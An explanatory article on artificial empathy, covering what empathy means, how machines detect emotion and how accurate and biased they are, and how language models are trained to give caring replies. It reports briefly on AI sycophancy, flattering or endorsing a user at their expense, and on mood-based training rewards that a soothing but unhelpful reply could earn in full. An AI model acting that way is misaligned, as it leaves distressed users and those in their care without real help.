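# Artificial empathy in caregiving and customer service: detecting emotion, sounding caring and acting out of concern

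## What is empathy, and which part of it is concern?

Artificial empathy is the design of machines that detect a person's emotions and respond in ways people take as empathic. These machines include robots in care homes, chatbots for people with anxiety or low mood, software that monitors callers' voices in call centres, and companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT also count, because people bring their troubles to them whether or not anyone designed them for it.

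The idea is about as old as conversational computing. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence for keywords and turned the user's own words into a question. If a user mentioned being unhappy, for example, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. People confided in it anyway, which disturbed Weizenbaum. He became a prominent critic of giving such work to computers.

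Rosalind Picard, also at MIT, later gave research on detecting emotion the name affective computing, in a 1995 report and a 1997 book. She proposed that computers should recognise human emotion from signals such as facial expression, tone of voice and skin conductance. Many current systems both detect emotion and reply to the user, whereas ELIZA only replied.

Estimates of how many people now turn to AI for support vary with the group surveyed and the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Only about half of US adults use chatbots at all, so one in ten adults is roughly a fifth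 of chatbot users. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study with a broader question, in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

More young people are turning to chatbots for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share had received professional counselling, and 63% of those who used chatbots this way had told nobody. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) covers a survey of 1,500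 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had done so at least once and 27% within the past month.

Company figures look much smaller than the survey figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude are "affective", but that is a share of conversations, while the surveys count people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) also describes people who come to this support by accident, starting with a practical task and ending up talking about how they feel, which may make the habit hard to recall in a survey.

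### Three things called empathy

In an invented case, a woman looks after her mother, who has dementia. Late one evening she types: "I snapped at her again. I can't do this any more." Most people would want whoever answers her to show empathy, but they would probably mean different things by it.

Psychologists also struggle to define empathy. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Davis, Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2026) have proposed a shared vocabulary, and they trace the confusion to two mistakes. The "jingle fallacy" is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The "jangle fallacy" is assuming that one thing is several because it has several names.

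Researchers use "empathy" for several different things, and they also use several different terms for the same part of it. In *These Things Called Empathy*, Batson (2011) lists eight distinct psychological states that researchers call empathy. He notes that "sympathy" is ambiguous too, since some philosophers use it to mean feeling what another person feels, while many psychologists use it to mean feeling sorry for them. A meta-analysis, *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, found researchers using "theory of mind", "emotion recognition", "empathic accuracy" and "perspective-taking" for what others call cognitive empathy. Davis and colleagues recommend that anyone making a research claim name the part they mean instead of using the global word. Debates about machines mostly concern three of these parts.

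Perspective taking is working out what another person thinks or feels. With the carer, it starts from small clues. "Again" suggests that it has happened before and that she is ashamed of it. "This" is harder to interpret, because she may mean this evening, looking after her mother, or living. A good reader would keep all three possibilities open and ask. Batson distinguishes imagining how she feels from imagining how one would feel in her place. People who do the second can get so caught up in their own reactions that they lose sight of hers. They may also decide that they would have kept their temper, and think less of her.

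Perspective taking is not inherently kind. In a discussion following the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson points out that a skilled chess player or negotiator uses it to thwart an opponent. In the same discussion, the primatologist Frans de Waal gives the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who understood what people wanted well enough to exploit them.

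Vicarious affect is feeling an emotion because another person feels it. Someone reading the carer's message might feel a little of her exhaustion and guilt. This can lead to kindness, but it can also become so overwhelming that the reader focuses on their own discomfort. Batson treats that discomfort, distress at seeing someone else suffer, as a separate concept. He cites a finding that parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress on seeing an infant cry, while parents at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion.

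Empathic concern is caring about another's welfare for its own sake, in a way that prompts a person to help. Davis and colleagues call it sympathy or compassion. It does not require sharing the other's feeling, since one can be concerned for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing. It also does not seem to require that the other person be like oneself. Batson and colleagues asked undergraduate women to read about a volunteer helping "Kayla", who had a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child and 5.22 for the dog. Batson explains that concern grows out of parental care, which people can extend to strangers and even to other species.

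### Helping for whose sake?

Concern has drawn special attention because of Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, which is that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism as "a motivational state with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare"; in egoism, the ultimate goal is one's own welfare. A person wants an ultimate goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a step towards something else. The definition deliberately does not require self-sacrifice, since a comforting hug can be altruistic even if it involves no sacrifice, and a martyr's motive may be glory.

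The distinction needs care because helping so often benefits the helper. Someone might write kindly to the carer because they hope for thanks, would feel guilty ignoring her, or want to relieve the distress her message caused them. Someone else could send the same words because they want her to be all right.

Batson and Shaw tell such motives apart by changing the situation and watching what the person does. In their example, Suzie is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she walks past Frank and invites John, Frank can infer that she was interested in the concert rather than in him.

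In the best-known experiment on this pattern, from 1981, Batson and colleagues had students watch another student, Elaine, receive electric shocks at random intervals while she did a task. The students saw what looked like live television, but Elaine was an actor on tape. She explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching whether they would take her place. To raise or lower concern, the researchers had given each student a questionnaire showing Elaine's values as either very like the student's own or very different. They also varied how easily students could leave. Some would have to watch eight more trials if they refused to take her place, and others could leave at once.

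If people help to end their own discomfort, they should help less when they can easily leave. This was true of students who saw Elaine as unlike themselves, but not of those with high concern for her. In In-Mind's *Altruism*, Batson's group counts more than 30 experiments that test the hypothesis against this and other self-interested explanations, and most of the results support it.

*Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by John Doris, Stephen Stich, Lachlan Walmsley and Armin Schulz, calls this research programme compelling but its findings inconclusive. One worry is that students may keep thinking about Elaine after leaving the room, so a concerned student could still be helping for their own peace of mind. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easy people thought it would be to forget the sufferer, and still found a link between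 concern and helping. Other self-interested motives remain untested, including the fear that God punishes those who refuse to help. A larger study by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), with 680 online participants, supports the link between empathy and helping, but such a link doesn't establish why people help.

Self-interest can also outweigh concern. When Batson's team told students that the shocks they could take in Elaine's place would be clearly painful, even those who felt for her helped less if they could easily leave, which is the pattern expected from self-interest. A failure to help is therefore weak evidence that concern is absent.

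Batson's case for human altruism deserves to be taken seriously, though it falls short of proof. His method is useful even to someone who doubts his conclusion. It tests a helper's motive by finding a situation in which benefiting the other person and gaining the helper's own reward require different actions.

### What the carer would need from whoever answers

Batson and Shaw describe a goal-directed motive as one that makes a person look for another route when something blocks the first. The motive may fade if helping would demand too much, but only reaching the goal satisfies it. Someone who wants the carer to be better off would therefore not stop at sending a sympathetic reply. They would want to know whether anyone could sit with her mother tonight, and whether she has ever had respite care, where someone else takes over for a while. If the local service had a waiting list, they would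 try a neighbour, a sister or the family doctor. They would get in touch the next day to ask how the night had gone.

They would also have to ask questions she might not welcome. "I can't do this any more" may be a figure of speech or a sign that she is thinking of suicide. "Snapped" probably means she spoke harshly, but it could mean she grabbed her mother's arm. The mother may be frightened or hurt, and she is not in the conversation. Concern for the daughter does not automatically extend to her mother. Batson's group acknowledges in In-Mind that this kind of altruism can produce unfair partiality towards whoever arouses it.

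Concern also depends on perspective taking to be helpful. Batson observes that people can feel for someone while misreading their state, and that the help they then offer is likely to be unsuitable. An answerer who thinks the carer is tired and needs a pep talk, when she is desperate, may care about her a great deal and still fail her. It is more doubtful that concern needs vicarious affect, since the carer might be better off with someone who stays calm.

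Expressed empathy is the words, tone or gestures that convey understanding and care, whatever lies behind them. Perceived empathy is how empathic the recipient, or an outside rater, judges the response to be. Both can differ from how much concern the answerer has. A district nurse who rings round for an emergency carer may sound brisk, and a question about the mother's safety may strike the daughter as an accusation. A warm paragraph about how hard caring is may make the daughter feel understood without changing either woman's situation. Raters often score AI replies as more empathic than human ones, but these scores measure perceived empathy and cannot show whether a machine can have concern.

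### Where a language model's caring words come from

Chatbots like ChatGPT run on language models, programs that calculate which words are likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous quantities of human writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The writing includes people consoling, advising and quarrelling with one another, so the model learns to reproduce what consolation usually looks like. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the result to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He thinks users are getting a synthesis of human empathy.

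A model that has only been pretrained will continue a cruel text as readily as a kind one. Post-training shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, and then on judgements about which of several replies is better, so that it gives the preferred kind more often.

Those judgements carry a risk, because people tend to like agreement. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A system that tells the carer anyone so worn out might lose patience is offering validation, which means treating her feeling as understandable. If, to please her, it adds that her mother brought it on herself, it moves to endorsement, which means agreeing with a view of who is to blame.

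Concern can also lead people to help less. In an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues, which Batson describes in the National Humanities Center discussion, help benefited the person in need in the short term but, for half the participants, also risked harming that person later. In that half, participants who had been led to feel concern helped less. The person in need might well have preferred the help and rated the more concerned participants lower. The survey figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In RAND's sample, 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter more than the quality of the advice.

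## How do machines detect what a person feels, and how often are they right?

The exhausted carer typed her message, so whoever answered could judge her feelings only from her words. If she had phoned, a machine could also have analysed her voice, and on a video call, her face too. Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from signals like these. Most systems record a signal, reduce it to features, pass the features to a model trained on labelled examples, and output an estimate.

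### From signal to estimate

To detect emotion from a face, software starts with a photograph or a video frame. It finds the face, levels the eyes, crops away the background and resizes what is left. Some systems then look for action units, which are visible muscle movements from a coding scheme that psychologists devised for human observers. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is a raised lip corner. The scheme does not assign emotions to these movements. Other systems learn their own features from the pixels, and a final layer converts those features into a score for each emotion.

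Even detecting facial movements is hard outside a laboratory. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automatic coding agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit, front-facing images. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%.

Voice features include tone, rhythm and speaking rate, and how these change over a sentence. Text features come from the words. A text classifier might well label the carer's "I can't do this any more" as sadness, but we would still not know what she means by "this". Bodily sensors record heart rate, or skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. These readings are a poor way to tell emotions apart. Barrett and colleagues note that skin conductance can go up, go down or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in many other emotional episodes.

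Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound as well as text, merge the middle steps, so nobody has to choose the features and the user just asks a question. The wording of that question can determine the result. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which one prompt told models to name exactly 25 emotions in every face. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance with that prompt, but it came close to the level at which two human experts agree when a different prompt set no number.

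Emotion-detection systems usually output either a label or ratings on two scales. The labels are typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The scales are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Weariness would score as unpleasant and calm, panic as unpleasant and excited. The scales suit mild or mixed states, which labels force into a single category. But anger and fear score similarly, since both are unpleasant and excited, and an angry caller needs a different response from a frightened one. The scales can also be coarse in practice. *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* (Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues, 2025) used only three levels for each scale when comparing GPT-4's ratings of emotive pictures with people's.

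### What the training labels record

A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so it can detect only what those labels record. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) describes two image collections that many face systems learn from. RAF-DB has about 30,000 images from the internet, each labelled by around 40 people. AffectNet has more than a million, about 450,000 of them labelled by hand. The labellers worked from photographs and couldn't ask the people in them how they felt, so the labels record what the faces looked like to strangers.

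In other collections, actors or volunteers pose each emotion on request, and the requested emotion becomes the label. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) calls acted expressions an unreliable source for genuine ones, because performing an emotion differs from experiencing it. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* (2026), a test of a phone's face sensor, shows the problem. Three human raters named the requested emotion 52% to 65% of the time, yet they agreed with one another almost exactly as often as chance would predict. The software scored 68%, higher than any of the raters, but that score measures how often it named the requested emotion, not how often it detected what the person felt.

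Experts disagree too. The benchmark that Hallmen's team re-examined has 2,500 computer-generated portraits, so there are no real feelings behind the faces. Four psychology experts rated each portrait for 40 emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.20 overall and 0.47 on the five emotions they agreed about most. For one portrait, one expert gave "relief" the maximum score of 7 while two others marked it absent.

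Asking people what they feel gets closer to the emotion itself, but they may be unaware of it or unable to put it into words. Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measure can yet establish what a person feels, and that what researchers call accuracy is agreement between judgements. An advertised accuracy of 90% means that in nine cases out of ten the system matched either someone's judgement of the emotion or the emotion someone was instructed to show.

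### Do faces show what people feel?

Much of this technology relies on the assumption that people scowl when angry, pout when sad and gasp when afraid, and that an observer can infer the feeling from the face. Barrett's team tested that assumption in a review of published research, which covered more than 1,000 findings according to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science. They found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to diagnose an emotion from a face.

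They give three reasons. Reliability is limited, because angry people often don't scowl. Specificity is lacking, because people also scowl when concentrating or confused. And researchers have not done enough to establish how far the findings apply to other situations and cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, took the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to show fear as a threat to attack.

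The review also argues that the usual test inflates agreement. Researchers show people a scowling face and have them choose from six emotion words, which rules out other answers such as "puzzled". When people can answer freely, agreement drops. In one such study, 65% of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces.

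Supporters of basic emotion theory accept that expressions vary. In their account, set out in *When You're Smiling* (2023), each emotion has a core facial pattern, which can change when, for instance, people suppress what they feel or follow local rules about what to show. Newer evidence also supports them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) criticizes earlier studies for mostly using small samples and six stereotyped expressions. It recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted the average feeling about each video very well and had largely the same meaning in all three places, although many expressions in Japan were subtler.

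These findings conflict less than the argument suggests. The video study predicts how a group of people felt on average, and it too found that individuals varied a great deal. A detector in a care home has to identify what one particular resident feels, so the critics' point matters more there, even if the basic-emotion account is right about the overall pattern.

Context can resolve some of the ambiguity in a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed in response to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately consistent faces. When viewers saw the scenario along with the photograph, their judgements changed. If the carer's mother has a tight mouth, she may be angry, in pain or trying to remember a name. Someone who knows that she has just had a fall, and how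 her face usually looks, has a much better chance of telling which, but many detectors get only the cropped face.

### How accurate are current systems?

General-purpose models now recognise emotions in posed photographs about as well as people do. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* used 672 pictures of 43 actors. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o scored 86%, Gemini 2.0 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%, and that fear was mistaken for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), GPT-4o was better than individual people at naming mental states from photographs of eyes, but pooled human answers were better than GPT-4o's. Hallmen's team scored eleven freely downloadable models by the probability each assigned to "yes", and every model agreed with an expert more closely than a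 second expert did.

Language models also do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. Passing such a test doesn't show that a model can notice when a particular caller is upset.

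Facial expression recognition systems score much lower on video than on posed stills. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised networks, multimodal models and a commercial program, FaceReader. Average recall, the share of each emotion's examples that a system labels correctly, was about 72% on posed stills and below 30% on the more natural video clips. On one set of clips, FaceReader did worse than random guessing. All the systems tended to favour the label "happy". The clips were acted, so the systems may do even worse in daily life. The paper also cites an earlier test in which a previous version of FaceReader scored 97% on standardised images and 31% on less controlled ones.

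Machines can recognise spontaneous expressions fairly accurately in a laboratory. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.7% accuracy for a specialised model on recordings of 41 people reacting naturally. When the model was trained on a different collection and tested only on happiness and disgust, it scored 86.1%. Good cameras and a short list of options probably help a lot. By contrast, Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite a comparison of eight commercial systems on 937 posed and spontaneous videos, in which accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%.

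In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemini models, all since superseded. The best model identified the emotion in 71% of gestures, compared with 77% for people, and in 47% of vocal expressions, compared with 45%. It identified 85% of positive gestures but only 59% of negative ones, while people identified about 77% of both. None of the models recognised "hurt" from gestures. A support tool with this bias would tend to miss the people who most need support.

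A model can also give a good explanation for a wrong answer, so a fluent account of why someone seems sad is weak evidence that they are. In one part of *MME-Emotion* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal models, GPT-4o scored 29.9 out of 100 for recognising emotions and 82.5 for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.6 and 80.5. Newer models may well do better on all these tests.

### Who the systems misread

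Age is the best-measured source of error. Wang tested five face models on 2,052 posed photographs of adults aged 19 to 80. Every model was less accurate on the oldest group than on the youngest, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human raters' accuracy also fell, by 8.6 points, so older faces are somewhat harder for both people and models to read. The models' errors, however, were clustered. Those trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but only about 31% of older ones, and labelled 62% of older neutral faces as sad or angry. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) found that the same tendency increased with age.

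A camera in a care home would mostly record faces at rest, so such a system could report distress all day in a resident who is simply sitting there. The fault may be fairly easy to reduce. When Wang retrained only the final layer of each network, using photographs of 36 older people, the gap shrank to about four points or less. That result comes from posed studio pictures, and nobody yet knows whether it would hold in a care home.

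Voice systems may have similar trouble, since few are trained on older speakers. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review in which only five of 92 speech datasets included people over 65.

*Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (2021) describes a study by Taati and colleagues in which software located facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, significantly less well in older people with dementia than in those living independently. Software locates these landmarks before it interprets an expression, so errors at this step probably make the interpretation less accurate. *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* (2021) found few reliable techniques for recognising the spontaneous expressions of people with dementia. The carer's mother, whose face might be her main way of showing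 distress, therefore belongs to a group on whom the technology has had little testing.

Evidence on ethnicity is thinner and more mixed. The test on 43 actors found no significant difference in accuracy by race or sex. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a huge collection of internet images and found weak but consistent stereotypes, with men overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. Its findings on race were subtle and varied with the software used to classify the faces. Researchers cannot check whether the accuracy of systems that use brain signals differs by ethnicity, because *See the Emotion* (2026) reports that no public dataset pairing such signals with faces records race or culture. Its own volunteers were mostly aged 18 to 35.

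Research on disability is even scarcer. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1 identify emotions while playing different characters, some of them physically disabled. It was less accurate when playing members of underrepresented groups. This is evidence about the model's stereotypes, but it doesn't measure how well the model would understand actual disabled people.

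### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with high accuracy figures can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose software listens to 1,000 callers, of whom 50 are distressed. It flags 90% of the distressed callers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would then flag 45 callers who are distressed and 95 who are not, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

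| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

It flags 140 people, and only 45 of them are distressed, so 32% of its alarms are right. The reason is that calm callers outnumber distressed ones by 19 to 1, and a small error rate in a large group produces more cases than a high success rate in a small one. In general, the share of correct alarms is

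sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of callers who are distressed. Here that is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32.

If half the callers were distressed, as might happen on a crisis line, 90% of the same software's alarms would be correct. If only one in a hundred were distressed, about 8% would be. To reach 90% with the original callers, the software's specificity would have to rise to about 99.5%. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often the alarms are correct. The software is right about 900 of the 1,000 callers, while a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 but miss every distressed caller.

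False alarms are a bigger problem when the software misreads some groups more often than others. If specificity were 80% among older callers because the software mistook ordinary elderly voices for unhappy ones, only 19% of its alarms about them would be right, assuming distress was as common among them as among other callers.

Whether 32% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a trained person asks the caller how they are, 95 unnecessary questions may be acceptable in order to find 45 people in distress. If the police go to the caller's home, or a permanent note goes on their file, the same error rate is much harder to defend. The five missed callers matter too, especially if staff have stopped listening for distress because they rely on the software to detect it.

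### What happens after a correct reading

Suppose the detector never makes a mistake, and registers that the carer is worn out, ashamed and close to giving up. A helpline could use that to put her through to someone who can arrange respite care. A company could use it to calm her down before she cancels a contract, and a companion app could use it to keep her talking. Her employer could use it to decide that she is unreliable, although some laws limit emotion recognition at work. At its best, detection gives a machine part of perspective taking, which can be used to help people or to defraud them. Whether anyone finds a sitter for her mother depends on what the operator has set the system up to do next, and for whose benefit.

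## How does a language model produce a caring reply?

When the carer types "I snapped at her again. I can't do this any more" into a chatbot, the software usually puts other text in front of her words, such as the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. It splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these numbers through many layers of calculation, and each layer adjusts them based on the text that came before. The model then produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is finished.

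A chatbot built on a language model uses the same calculation to recognize that a user is sad and to produce a kind reply, drawing on what the model learned in pretraining and post-training. It doesn't need a separate step that labels the user as sad and then looks up something kind to say.

### An average of many people's comforting

Mark Thornton's article *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) centres on a comparison with guesses at a cow's weight. The statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of these guesses at a livestock fair in 1906. Some were too high and others too low, so most of the error cancelled out when he averaged them.

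People make different mistakes when they comfort others. One changes the subject, another is brisk, and another talks at length about their own mother. But many of them say something like "that sounds exhausting". A model that has learned what people typically write will tend to reproduce the common responses and leave out the individual mistakes. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that this is a "mundane mechanism", and that it gives us no more reason to call the model superhuman than we have to call a crowd's average guess of a cow's weight superhuman.

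This analogy plausibly explains why AI replies seem so polished, but it has limits. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If most people rush to give advice, an average of their replies will too. Also, a cow has one correct weight, while the best reply to "I can't do this any more" depends on what the carer means. A model takes her words into account, so it is closer to averaging the replies that people gave to similar messages. But a reply that suits most people who write such a message could still be badly wrong for her.

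### Ten tactics in a predictable order

If models smooth out individual differences, their replies should resemble one another. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), using 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support on Reddit.

The team sorted the content of the replies into ten tactics. Emotional expression gives the writer's reaction ("I'm so sorry"), empowerment praises the other person's strengths, and paraphrasing restates what they said. Reappraisal offers a different way to see the situation, information supplies facts, and self-disclosure describes a similar experience the writer has had. The remaining tactics are validation, advice, assistance (an offer to do something for the person) and questioning.

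In the first of two studies, three language models and 27 people with a background in psychology answered posts from a set of 101, and human coders marked the tactic in each phrase. The second study used 1,000 posts, the top-voted comment of at least 100 words on each, and replies to the same posts from three newer models. Another language model did the coding.

Most of the AI replies followed one pattern, which the team wrote as a formula:

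X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

Each letter stands for a tactic: X for emotional expression, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for empowerment, A for advice, I for information and R for reappraisal. Square brackets mean any of the tactics inside them, a plus sign means one or more in any order, and a question mark means the item is optional. An invented reply to the carer shows how the notation works.

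| Part of the pattern | Reply | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| X? | "I'm so sorry." | Emotional expression |
| [PV]+ | "It sounds as if you're worn out and ashamed of losing your temper. Anyone caring around the clock would struggle." | Paraphrasing, validation |
| [XE]? | "You're clearly a devoted daughter." | Empowerment |
| [AIP]+ | "Next time, try stepping into another room. A short pause gives anger time to fade." | Advice, information |
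| [VXER]+ | "One bad evening doesn't cancel out everything you do for her." | Reappraisal |
| [AIP]+ | "You could also look into respite care, which gives carers some time off." | Advice, information |
| [VXER]+ | "You're stronger than you think, and you're not alone." | Empowerment, validation |
| [AIP]+ | "Try to get some sleep tonight." | Advice |

It is a decent reply, and she might be glad of it. But it includes no questions about what she means by "this", whether her mother is hurt, or whether she has already tried to get respite care.

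In the first study, the pattern or a shorter version of it matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies, and where it matched, it covered 85% to 92% of the reply. It matched 60% to 83% of each model's replies in the second study, which was a fairer test because the team had worked out the pattern from the first study's replies. The pattern matched 40% of the replies by people with a psychology background and 6% of the Reddit comments. Raters who didn't know who wrote each reply still gave the first three models 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the human writers.

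The models rarely asked questions or offered help. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of its replies and never offered help, although "I'm here for you" would have counted as an offer. Neither of the other models did either in more than 11% of its replies. A chatbot can't sit with the carer's mother, so it may be right to offer little, but it could easily ask a question. Gueorguieva and colleagues link both tactics to empathic concern. They also link advice to it, and GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies, so these counts are a poor measure of concern.

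The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat more uniform than they are. Each model is in effect a single writer, answering every post under the same instruction to act as a peer supporter and keep to 100 to 150 words. The human replies came from many people, and the Reddit commenters had no instructions. Someone who answered a thousand posts would probably fall into habits too. Still, the habits were strikingly similar across models from three different developers. The study didn't test chatbots that remember earlier conversations or are told to adopt a particular personality, and newer models than these six may write differently.

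The results only partly fit Thornton's argument. In the first study, the tactics people used most were also the ones the models used most, as one would expect of an average. But 68% of the Reddit comments described the commenter's own experience, and the models in the first study never did this. A true average of online comforting would often include statements like "my mum had dementia too". Post-training has presumably removed them, since they would be false coming from a chatbot.

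### Training on examples and on rewards

Before general-purpose models became good at writing caring replies, researchers trained models on example conversations. In 2019 a team at Facebook and the University of Washington released EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations in which one person described an emotional situation and another responded. ESConv, released in 2021, contains conversations between people seeking support and people trained to give it, with each of the supporter's turns labeled by strategy, such as asking a question or offering a suggestion. EPITOME, from 2020, is a scheme for scoring replies on how strongly they express an emotional reaction, convey an interpretation of the person's feelings, and explore what the person has left unsaid.

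A model trained on such conversations learns to imitate the supporters in them. There are few good examples to learn from, and the model may respond badly to a situation unlike any of them. Reinforcement learning avoids these problems by having the model write its own replies. The replies are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but there is no correct answer to the carer's message.

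In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on conversations in which a second model played the person in need. Each simulated person had a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the second model reasoned about how the reply would make that person feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the training reward. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of simulated support conversations, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The most successful version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Versions that didn't do this tended to settle into stock phrases such as "You're not alone".

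These gains may partly reflect what one simulator scores highly, because DeepSeek-V3 normally played the user in both training and testing. The simulator's scores do correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some reassurance. A bigger problem for the carer is that the reward depends only on how the user feels at the end of the conversation, and the training instructions were to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. A reply that soothed the daughter without mentioning her mother could receive the full reward.

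Other researchers have tried to reward something closer to progress. *MICA* (2026) represents a person's unmet needs as three numbers, for understanding (*x*), emotional support (*y*) and a more active kind of help (*z*). The distance from having every need met is

*d* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²),

and a reply earns the amount by which it shortens that distance. Suppose the carer already feels understood, but her need for emotional support stands at 3 and her need for active help at 4. The distance is 5. A reply that met only the emotional need would cut it to 4 and earn 1, and one that met only the need for help would cut it to 3 and earn 2. Scoring each reply by its own contribution also keeps a poor reply from getting credit merely because the conversation was already going well.

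A person's needs may change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many systems score every turn against the same written criteria, although a person may want reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later.

Similar methods can train systems for practical tasks, so they could be used in customer service. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) generates several possible replies to the same message and predicts how a simulated user would feel about each. A positive emotion scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1, and training favours replies that score higher than the alternatives.

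Rewards may also help explain why AI replies are so alike. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, warn that reinforcement learning can amplify repetitive patterns. If replies that paraphrase, validate and then advise score well, for example, training makes that sequence more common. Their system also rewards the steps before the reply, in which the model analyses the conversation, infers the person's emotional state and chooses a strategy.

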